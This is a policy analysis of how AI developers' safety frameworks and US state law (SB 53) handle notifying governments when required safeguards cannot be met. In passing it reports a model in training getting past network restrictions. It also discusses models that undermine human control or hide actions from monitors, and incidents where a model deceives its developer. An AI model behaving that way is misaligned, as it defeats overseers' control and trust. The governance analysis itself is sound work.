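# Telling governments when an AI developer cannot meet its own safeguards

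## What can a developer do when it cannot meet its own safeguards?

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the dangerous abilities its models might acquire and the protections each ability calls for. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar policies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The companies write these policies themselves and can change them, although legislators in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them.

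Developers' safety frameworks assume that safeguards will be ready when a model becomes dangerous enough to need them, but they may not be. A developer may find that a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards, and that the developer cannot put those safeguards in place. This is an unresolved threshold crossing. Safeguards include protection against theft of the model, limits on its use, monitoring, and alignment work, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend.

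### From a threat to a decision

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a fairly typical example of such a policy. The company identifies the main paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, for instance by helping someone carry out a cyber attack, and works out the minimum set of abilities the model would need. That minimum is the capability threshold, which the company calls a Critical Capability Level.

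Google DeepMind then runs tests built around each threat before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and it tries to give the model the tools and computing power that a real user might add. It also sets an alert threshold a little below the critical one, so that it gets a warning before a later version crosses the critical threshold between two rounds of testing. For AI research ability, it can also look at how much its models are speeding up its own work, because it does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does.

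Some safeguards govern use of the model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring conversations and checking who the users are. Others protect the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without most of the safeguards on use. Google DeepMind grades weight security on a rising scale borrowed from RAND, an American research organisation. It recommends a strengthened level 2 for models that pass its thresholds on weapons, cyber attacks or manipulation, level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The company reasons that someone with a model of this last kind and enough computers could reach far more powerful systems in a short time.

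Finally, someone has to decide whether the risk that remains after safeguards, called the residual risk, is acceptable. Staff estimate this risk and, for a model above a critical threshold, also write a safety case, an argument for accepting the risk that others can check. At Google DeepMind, the estimate and any safety case go to "the appropriate governance function", which the company does not identify further. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter Frontier Risk, criticises the reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability, and the criticism seems fair. Under Anthropic's more specific *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. At OpenAI, an internal group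 of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards to require.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Many of the same companies have also agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The 16 companies in the announcement included firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates. Two of the eight numbered paragraphs in the text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), concern an unresolved threshold crossing.

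Under Paragraph IV, companies are to develop or deploy a model further only if they assess that the residual risk would stay below the thresholds they have set. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risk below those thresholds.

Under paragraph VII, companies are to publish how they carry out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the more detailed material with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters.

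Keeping one of these promises does not fulfill the other. Paragraph IV has no exception for a company that has informed its government, and paragraph VII applies whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. A company that tells its home government everything but continues training a model above its thresholds has therefore kept paragraph VII and broken paragraph IV. A company that halts without telling anyone has kept paragraph IV, but whether it has kept paragraph VII depends on the meaning of "as appropriate".

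Paragraph IV makes no exception for what competitors do, but each company sets its own thresholds. A company may base them on capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards or "other relevant risk factors", which arguably allows a threshold that changes with rivals' behaviour. The commitments are also voluntary, and companies may change their approach if they explain the change publicly.

### Four courses

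A developer that cannot meet its own safeguards can stop, carry on under interim measures, change the standard (or argue that going ahead adds little risk), or inform a government. It can combine these, and a notice to a government would probably accompany one of the others.

The original answer was to stop. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not implement adequate protections before reaching the next level. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, also found conditions for halting in the policies it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

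A company that cannot meet its own safeguards can withhold the model from the public, stop using it internally or stop training it. If the missing safeguard is security against theft, withholding release is not enough, because the weights could still be stolen from the company's servers.

Developers held back models or delayed training in 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, said the company was pausing internal training or holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards. After a model in training got past network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to strengthen weight security and alignment.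 Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei called this delay of at least six weeks substantial, since leading American companies are often only a few months apart. These halts show that companies will accept some delay, but they are weak evidence on whether a company would stop for a year while a rival caught up.

Interim measures are protections weaker than the required ones. A developer might confine a model to a few trusted staff, or keep its weights on an isolated cluster and review everything the model does. Some of this already happens for other reasons. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. In August, OpenAI also made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which adds roughly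 20% to the computing they need, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But the developer chose the required level because it thought anything less was too little, so to rely on interim measures it has to argue, usually to its own executives, that a lower level will do for a while.

A developer can always change the standard, since companies treat these frameworks as documents to revise. Some revisions clearly reflect a better understanding of a threat, but others are made around the time the standard would start to constrain the company. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework, just after concluding that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber attacks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The timing does not show that the new standard will be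 weaker, and OpenAI tightened several practices in the same period.

Anthropic made the larger change in February 2026, when it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that one critic, Nathan Calvin, accuses the company of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Anthropic (2026) said in an April update that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate. That is true, but it would have had that freedom without any policy.

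A developer making the marginal-risk argument keeps its standard but claims that releasing its model adds little risk because other developers' models already pose a similar one. OpenAI allowed for this argument in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, and The Decoder noted the condition that overall risk must not increase. Google DeepMind can accept weight security below its recommended level if that security matches or exceeds what other developers apply to comparable models.

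Anthropic gives the fullest defence of proceeding without the safeguards. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. When this argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the decision, and if the risk across the industry is high, Anthropic must also set out how it compares with competitors.

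The argument is strongest when a comparable model with weaker protections is already public. It is much weaker as a general rule, because every developer can make it about every other developer, and then nobody has to meet the standard. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) makes a related point about weight security, which it describes as a collective-action problem because one company's protections lose much of their social value if the rest of the field does not adopt them.

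Informing a government does not by itself reduce the risk. For example, it does not make the model's weights any harder to steal. The benefit depends on how the government responds. It might help with security, order a halt, press a rival to hold back too, or do nothing. Google DeepMind aims to share information with authorities about an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but only where it thinks sharing will help.

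### A fictional case

In this invented case, a developer has trained a model that can automate the work of its AI research teams. Its safety framework calls for security that can stop the leading states from stealing the model's weights. The developer is at least a year from that level, and a rival is months from having a comparable model.

A developer could realistically find itself unable to meet its own safeguards. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. For such models, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's level 4, including protection against teams backed by top-tier states. Google DeepMind assigns the same level to models that could fully automate a research team. Both say the whole field would need to adopt it.

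None of these options works well for the hypothetical company. A one-year halt would last longer than its lead over its rival. Interim measures might keep out ordinary criminals, but the framework is concerned with states. The company cannot make the marginal-risk argument until the rival catches up, because there is no similar model whose security it could compare with its own. After that, the argument depends on how poorly the rival protects its own weights.

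Anthropic's current policy would not clearly settle the matter either. The company promises to delay if it is in the lead and has clear evidence that no competitor will "soon" develop such a model, but only while it believes its lead is significant. A lead of a few months may not count as significant, and a rival that close behind may develop the model "soon". Another clause would require Anthropic to match a rival's strong protections or wait, but only if it had strong evidence of what the rival was doing.

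### Three messages a government might receive

A notice is a message from a developer to a public authority about a model's capabilities, risks or missing safeguards. Developers that cannot meet their own safeguards could report quite different things in their notices.

A developer can report that a model has reached a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI publicly wrote that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level, and on 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had. OpenAI meant that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could discover new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out attacks on them without human direction. The announcement was about the model's capabilities and came with a description of stronger safeguards, so readers had no reason to conclude that OpenAI was unable to provide them.

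A notice that safeguards are missing is probably harder to send than a notice that a model has crossed a risk threshold, because the developer must admit to falling short of its own policy, and it may not agree that it has. Fortune (2026) describes such a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High risk for cyber attacks. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI had failed to put required protections against misalignment in place. OpenAI replied that its framework required them only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently over long periods, which it said the model had not shown. Both sides accepted the High rating but disagreed about which safeguards it required, so an authority that had received only a threshold notice would not have known about the dispute.

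The remaining kind of report covers harm that has already occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that Astra had no part in it, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats the incident and Astra's possible threshold crossing as separate developments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers model reporting separately from the external reporting of critical safety incidents. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, likewise requires reporting of a "critical safety incident", a term it defines.

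In the invented case, the developer could send a threshold notice as soon as its tests showed that the model could do the research teams' work. It could report the missing safeguards once its security staff had estimated the delay, perhaps in the same week. It could send a notice of harm only after someone discovered a theft, by which time another party could be running the model. Only the report of missing safeguards would give an authority advance warning that the weights would be exposed for a year.

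## What have developers promised to tell governments?

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both promised in their safety frameworks to inform governments. Google DeepMind has kept its promise through several revisions of its framework. Anthropic removed its promise in February 2026 and now regularly publishes risk reports.

The wording of these promises matters because the companies wrote them and will interpret them. Promises can differ in how early they apply, how firmly they bind the company, and whether they name a particular agency. They can also differ in whether they specify what the company will send, by when, and what will happen to the model while an authority considers the matter.

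### Google DeepMind's clause

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes its promise in the "Disclosures" section of the *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), which covers Google's frontier models. If Google assesses that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level "that poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it will "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities", but only where sharing will help the safety of frontier AI.

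The clause applies only if Google finds that the model has crossed a critical threshold and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety as a whole. Google makes these judgments itself, although it may involve outside experts. A government that suspected a problem could not trigger the clause.

The framework does not define "unmitigated" or "material". Read literally, an unmitigated risk is one that Google has done nothing to reduce. The clause would then almost never apply, because Google applies some safeguards to all its models. A developer that cannot meet its own safeguards will also almost always have done something, such as restricting access or partly improving its security. It makes more sense to call a risk unmitigated when the safeguards have not reduced it to an acceptable level.

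"Aim to" is a weak commitment because Google could decide not to share information in a particular case and still maintain that it had aimed to. The condition that sharing must help safety weakens it further, because Google has to predict what an authority would do with the information, which the authority is often better placed to know. For example, a security service might already be watching a group that is trying to steal model weights.

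Google does not name a country or agency. It says that, where appropriate and subject to confidentiality, security and the protection of proprietary information, it may share the model characteristics relevant to the risk, the design and results of its tests, and its plans for safeguards with their expected effect. A company without such plans would have other things to report, such as how long its safeguards will fall short, who can access the weights in the meantime and whether it intends to keep training.

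Google's framework sets no deadline for sending the information, so Google could send it long after its assessment without departing from the text. Google also does not promise to hold the model back until an authority has replied. Elsewhere in the framework, Google writes that it may engage governments, where appropriate, to inform how it develops and releases models, but it does not commit to doing so.

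Google has good reason to insist on confidentiality, because a file describing a dangerous model and the gaps in its protection would be valuable to a thief. A global company might also prefer not to name one agency, since the right one will depend on the threat. But neither point explains why Google says only that it aims to share the information, or why it sets no date.

### What changed between version 2.0 and version 3.1

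The clause has barely changed since February 2025, when Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025). The company then aimed to share "information", not "relevant information", if sharing would help "the development of safe AI". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) introduced the present wording that September. The new condition is perhaps slightly wider, since protecting an existing model would count as helping the safety of frontier AI even if it did not help anyone develop a safe model.

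Other changes to the framework affect the clause more. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said that if a model posed risks that readily available safeguards could not handle, the company's response might include "putting deployment or further development on hold" until it had adequate safeguards. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 omit this passage, which was the company's plainest description of an unresolved threshold crossing.

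Google still releases a model above a critical threshold to outsiders only after an internal governance function has accepted the residual risk. Its rules on weight security also imply that it should not develop such a model further if the security is inadequate, but it no longer says explicitly that a halt might follow. Google has also become a little less confident in its process. In version 3.0 it believed that it could "reliably" prevent the deployment of models with unacceptable risk, but it dropped the word "reliably" in version 3.1.

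Google also changed how it treats models that might undermine human control. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 had two critical levels for this risk. At Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, Google could not rule out that a model would significantly undermine human control without added safeguards. It suggested an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. At Level 2, even monitoring could not detect the problem or rule it out, and Google listed no safeguard, saying only that it was researching approaches. A model at Level 2 would therefore have counted as an unresolved threshold crossing by definition, and it would have met the notice clause's requirement that a model reach a Critical Capability Level.

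In version 3.1, Google turned Level 1 into a Tracked Capability Level, a new, lower category for risks of significant but not severe harm. Level 2 has no counterpart in that version. The notice clause still refers only to critical levels, so it no longer covers a model that might significantly undermine human control, unless that model also crosses a critical threshold for something else, such as AI research. The clause also does not cover models that reach only a new tracked level for weaker help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks.

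Google described its earlier approach to loss of control as illustrative, and it included no rules for accepting the risk. Google now periodically assesses models at the tracked level, including their riskier uses inside the company, and adds safeguards if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable. This is probably a better way to manage the risk, but a government is less likely to hear about the risk.

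### How a rival's weak security can make a notice unnecessary

Google does not explain how its notice clause relates to its rules for accepting risk. It would be odd for the company to accept a risk as tolerable and also report it as unmitigated and material, so it presumably will not send a notice about a risk it has accepted.

The rules for a model above a critical threshold cover safeguards on use and security for the weights. If the danger is misuse, for example in cyber attacks, the safeguards on use must be adequate only before outside release. If the danger is in AI research, they must also be adequate before high-risk internal use, such as letting the model automate research. In either case, adequate safeguards on use are not a condition for developing the model further.

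Weight security is a condition for further development as well as release. Google can meet this condition by reaching the recommended security level, by judging a lower level adequate (for example, because it matches or exceeds the security of comparable models), or by judging that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

Google's comparison with other models is loose and does not specify whether the benchmark is the best-protected rival, the average or the worst. Google may also know little about how other companies protect their weights, since they have good reason to keep this secret. Because the comparison is only an example, Google could find its security adequate on other grounds.

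Suppose a Google model reaches the critical threshold for cyber attacks. Google recommends a strengthened form of RAND's security level 2 for such a model, but suppose the company has only reached ordinary level 2. If a rival protects a comparable model at ordinary level 2, Google can judge its own security adequate, and it then has no unmitigated risk to report. The rival could reason the same way about Google, and no government would hear from either company.

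Google makes a similar comparison for safeguards on use that are meant to prevent misuse. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other public models are as capable and have few safeguards. For models that can accelerate AI research, it instead considers how effective the safeguards on use are, how the model tends to behave and how severe related events have been.

The comparison has also become easier to make. Under version 2.0, Google DeepMind might adjust its recommended security level if a model was much like others that were widely available and "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Since version 3.0, the other models need only be publicly available and have weaker security. A rival's model was previously evidence that the capability might be fairly harmless, but is now evidence that better security at Google would achieve little,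 however dangerous the capability is. On the other hand, Google presented its rules for accepting risk as examples in version 3.0 and made them conditions in version 3.1.

Google is right that stronger protection of its own models does limited good if a thief can take an equally capable model from a company with weaker protection. But this seems to be a reason to tell a government. Google writes that its security recommendations will be effective only if the entire field applies them, and governments are among the few bodies that could get the field to do so. They will not learn from this clause that the whole field has fallen short, because the clause allows Google to accept its own risk when that happens.

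The clause also depends on Google having assessed the model. Google may skip its usual tests before a small private release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if it accepts the risk, and it assesses other versions "as appropriate". A model could therefore spend some time inside the company before anyone formally concluded that it had crossed a threshold. The review of high-risk internal uses should shorten that time for models that can do AI research, but the clause has no similar safeguard against delay.

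### Anthropic's promise to notify the US government

Anthropic made a shorter, firmer promise. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), effective May 2025, it wrote that it "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than the ASL-2 Standard. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for a graded set of protections. ASL-2 was the baseline for its models at the time, with security that could probably stop most opportunistic attackers.

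The promise predates version 2.2, which Anthropic describes as a minor revision that amended one footnote. It probably dates from the major revision of October 2024, because Anthropic does not mention a new promise to the government in its notes on version 2.1, from March 2025.

Anthropic required ASL-3 security, which went beyond the baseline, if a model could, for instance, significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons, or fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. ASL-3 security was meant to stop most attackers, including organised criminals, but not a state that targeted Anthropic specifically.

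Unlike Google's, this promise applied to every such model, whether or not Anthropic had the stronger protections ready. It also applied when Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, because the company then had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic expected that it might be unable to rule out the risk for a substantial period, even though the model was not demonstrably close to the threshold. A government could therefore have received an early warning, although the warning might have reflected only the difficulty of testing the model.

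Anthropic's "will notify" is also easier to check than Google's "aim to share". Anthropic's staff could report breaches of its policy anonymously, and the company promised to commission an outside review of its main procedural commitments about once a year. Google assesses its own adherence to its framework at least annually, but it is hard to see how anyone would establish that the company had not aimed to share information.

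The promise still had serious gaps. Anthropic did not specify which agency it would notify, when, or what the notice would contain. It would have given the same kind of notice about any model that needed protections above ASL-2, whether ASL-3 or ASL-4, and it had not yet spelled out ASL-4 in detail. Most importantly, Anthropic did not promise to tell the government if it lacked the protections that a model needed.

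Anthropic had other plans for that situation, at least for ASL-3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that were quicker or simpler but gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on a single isolated network. If no such measure was adequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. If the problem was weight security, it would delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place. It expected to need these stronger restrictions only rarely.

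The company said it would share its plan for interim measures with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but did not mention telling the government. Arguably it had less need to, because it had promised not to leave the gap in its safeguards open, and deleting the weights of a model it could not protect would leave little to warn anyone about.

Two footnotes to version 2.2 went further. One concerned models that Anthropic trained but did not release publicly, or released only to a limited group. Anthropic normally published summaries of its tests and safeguards when it deployed a model, but for these models it said it would "likely instead share evaluation details" with a US government entity. This was a prediction rather than a promise, but it covered the models the public would know least about.

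In the other footnote, number 17, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It based this on the marginal-risk argument. If it did lower its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and "invest significantly in making a case to the U.S. government" for regulation that would bring the risk down to acceptable levels.

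Google and Anthropic both allowed themselves to do less if a rival did less, but only Anthropic would have had to go to the government if it used that freedom. The footnote did not define how much counted as a significant investment. Making a case for regulation also differs from sending a notice, because Anthropic could have argued for a new law in general terms without revealing much about its own models. Even so, the government would have heard from Anthropic when the company began to lower its standards on the basis of the marginal-risk argument.

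### What Anthropic does instead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains neither the promise to notify the government nor footnote 17. Its change log describes the version as a comprehensive rewrite and does not mention either removal. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no notice clause either.

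The main replacement is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all the company's publicly deployed models. It also covers models in internal use if they could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research than the models in earlier reports, or if Anthropic uses them for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

Unlike in the old notices, Anthropic will discuss in its Risk Reports whether it believes it has crossed the thresholds in its recommendations for the industry and, where relevant, whether it is meeting the corresponding safeguard standards. An honest report would therefore reveal any threshold Anthropic had crossed without meeting those standards. Anthropic will also explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks and describe any changes to its safeguards since the previous report.

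If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of this kind than any it has publicly analysed, it will publish an analysis of that model within 30 days. The 30 days start only when Anthropic makes this determination. The rule would not cover a model that Anthropic had finished training and stored but was not using, even though someone could still steal its weights.

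Governments have no special access to these reports. Anthropic may remove material from the public version to protect public safety, national security, trade secrets or personal privacy. Since July, it has promised to disclose each redaction and try to justify it briefly. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and in some cases outside reviewers do too. Anthropic chooses these reviewers with the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and must use at least one if the report covers a model above its threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are significant. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days.

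The reviewers Anthropic chooses need experience of testing dangerous capabilities, reasons to be candid and no financial interest in the company. A government testing body might well qualify, but Anthropic has no obligation to choose one. A private organisation could therefore see evidence about a dangerous model without the US government seeing it.

Anthropic still promises to tell governments about one type of risk, from AI systems that could help a well-resourced team develop novel chemical or biological weapons. It will identify the most concerning ways an attack might happen, recommend how to detect and respond to them early, and share this work with policymakers. This could be useful to a health or defence ministry, but it concerns threats in general, and Anthropic could do it without revealing whether any of its own models had reached the threshold.

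Version 3.4's closest successor to footnote 17 is a requirement that Anthropic describe its advocacy. It applies if Anthropic finds that the risk from AI systems across the industry is high and relies partly on the marginal-risk argument to go ahead. Besides comparing itself with competitors, the company must then describe the benefits of continuing and what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation, including its contact with policymakers. Footnote 17 would have required Anthropic to make a case to the government. The new requirement is only to report what it did, so Anthropic could meet it even if it had done very little.

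When the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, both the board and the Trust must approve the decision. This is a real constraint, because the company's leaders must defend the decision to people who can refuse. However, both bodies are part of Anthropic's governance, and neither can do anything about a rival's safeguards.

Anthropic has promised to delay while it has a significant lead, or until it matches rivals with strong protections. It has also promised to make a significant effort to copy a competitor's safeguard if that safeguard is much better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, though it will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

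None of these commitments covers the situation that footnote 17 addressed, in which a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the commitments do not cover, but it does not commit to doing so. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. A government might be able to help by asking several developers about their security, but the commitments do not mention sharing information with governments.

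Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework published to meet the requirements of California's SB 53. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), it was the first major AI company to publish such a plan before the law took effect in January 2026. The plan covers how the company evaluates cyber, biological, nuclear and loss-of-control risks and how it responds to safety incidents. An incident plan deals with harm or danger that has already appeared, so it need not cover a model that has caused no incident but lacks the security it needs.

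### The promises compared

The table lists the promises that could lead a company to tell a government about an unresolved threshold crossing. It includes Anthropic's Risk Reports, although they are written for the public.

| | Google, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 2.2: notice | Anthropic, version 2.2: footnote 17 | Anthropic, version 3.4: Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Model at a critical threshold with an "unmitigated and material" risk | Model needs more than baseline protections | Anthropic lowers its safeguards because of a rival | Every 3–6 months, plus extra analysis of riskier models |
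| Commitment | "Aim to share" | "Will notify" | "Will invest significantly" in making a case | "Will publish" |
| Recipient | "Appropriate" authorities | A "relevant" US government entity | US government | The public |
| Content | May include model details, test results and plans for safeguards | Not specified | Overall risk and the case for regulation | Risks, thresholds crossed and state of safeguards, with redactions |
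| Deadline | None | None | None | 30 days for analysis of a riskier model in internal use |
| Effect on the model | None stated | None from the notice; other rules require equivalent protection, withdrawal or a pause | Safeguards may weaken | Board and Trust must approve if the marginal-risk argument plays a major role |

Version 2.2 offered the most dependable warning, but that warning could have been a single sentence. Google describes a more useful warning but leaves itself many ways to avoid sending it. Version 3.4 should reveal the most about missing safeguards, although Anthropic tells everyone at once and can remove the sensitive parts. No company promises in these texts to tell a particular authority, by a particular date, that it cannot protect a model.

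### The fictional case under each text

The hypothetical developer has a model that can automate its AI research. The developer is at least a year away from adequate security and only months ahead of a rival.

Under Google's text, the model has reached the threshold for automated AI research. The developer cannot yet point to a rival's security to justify its own, although it might find another reason to call its own adequate. An honest assessment would probably find the risk unmitigated and material. The developer should then aim to inform an authority, and its year-long plan to improve security is the kind of information Google lists for sharing.

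But the developer has no deadline. If it spends a few months discussing whether to send a notice, the rival will have a comparable model, perhaps with security that is no better. The developer can then judge its own security adequate by comparison and decide not to send the notice, even though the danger has grown because a state could now steal such a model from either company.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the developer would have to notify the US government because the model needs more than baseline protections. The policy set no deadline for this notice. If the developer was using the model only internally, it would probably also share its test results. It would not have to mention that it was a year away from adequate security. If it had already built a model that could replace an entry-level researcher, the government would have received much the same notice about that model,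 and might not realise that the situation had become more serious.

The developer would also have to deal with the gap. The rules on missing safeguards covered only ASL-3, and this model would need at least ASL-4, but the same approach would mean finding equally strong interim protection or deleting the weights. Few companies would willingly delete their most valuable model with a rival months behind. Footnote 17 would let the developer lower its standard if the rival was close enough and lacked equivalent protections, and it would be strongly tempted to do so. It would then have to publish the change and press the US government for regulation, so officials would probably learn about the gap, but only after the developer had decided to accept it.

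Under version 3.4, the developer would not have to send the government anything. If it used the model to do research, it would have to publish an analysis of the risks within 30 days of determining that they were significantly greater than before. The analysis might not compare the developer's security with the recommended level. The government might have to wait for that comparison until the next full Risk Report, which could be several months away, and by then the rival might have caught up.

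Announcing that such a model has no adequate protection against states would also invite them to steal it, so the developer would have good reason to redact the fact that a government most needs. An outside reviewer and a few hundred employees would still see it. Version 3.4 does not stop a company from telling a government privately, but it contains no promise to do so.

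## What must developers report under US state laws?

State laws now specify which agency AI developers must notify and by when, details that Google and Anthropic left out of their promises to notify governments. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier AI developers to report certain events to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency. New York and Illinois have copied much of SB 53, and most provisions of their laws take effect in January 2027.

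However, these laws require a company to report an incident only after serious harm, or after a model has deceived its developer. An unresolved threshold crossing may involve neither. A state would learn about one mainly from the confidential summaries that large developers must send about the risks of using their models internally, and the summaries may leave it out.

### Which developers and which risks

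Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must report incidents, but large ones have additional duties, and the law's civil penalties apply only to them.

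Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, to which a developer would materially contribute through its "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

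- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The statutory definition excludes risks from information that the public can already find in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore cannot use this exception on the grounds that a rival's chatbot gives the same answers. That marginal-risk argument may justify a release under the company's own framework, but it does not take the risk outside the definition.

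The hypothetical developer's problem does not fit the definition well, because the ability to automate AI research is not on the list of dangers. A government that stole the model might use it to build a much more capable system, which might then take part in an attack, but the developer could reasonably doubt that this is foreseeable enough to count. But the definition also mentions "storage", and a company stores its weights whether or not anyone is using the model, so lawyers could probably argue either side.

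### When a company must report an incident

The law recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and results in harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

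A frontier developer must report any critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The report includes the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. If the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This shorter deadline applies only once a critical safety incident has occurred, so a dangerous situation alone does not trigger it.

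If a foreign state copied the hypothetical developer's weights, the clause on weights would not require the developer to report the theft until it led to an injury or a death. By then the thief could have been running the model for months. The law's whistleblower section uses a wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes thefts that cause only property damage, but that definition does not govern what companies must report.

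Under SB 53, an unresolved threshold crossing is not a reportable incident when the risk is misuse or theft. Even a theft may not be reportable, so weak protection against theft certainly is not. A model that could help someone build a weapon but has not done so is not reportable either.

Loss-of-control risks are a partial exception, because a model's deception of its developer is reportable even if nobody is harmed. Suppose staff doing ordinary work discover that a model has been hiding its actions from the company's monitoring system, and the company has no better monitor. The company must report this if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and Cal OES might then learn that the safeguards have failed. But the company would not have to report the same ability if it had appeared in a test designed to bring it out. Developers look for dangerous abilities largely through tests,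 so this exclusion probably covers much of the early evidence.

The exclusion is sensible because without it developers would have a reason to avoid difficult tests. But legislators also wrote in their findings that timely incident reports would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". Dangerous capabilities can emerge long before they cause harm, and the definitions do little to bring them to the state's attention.

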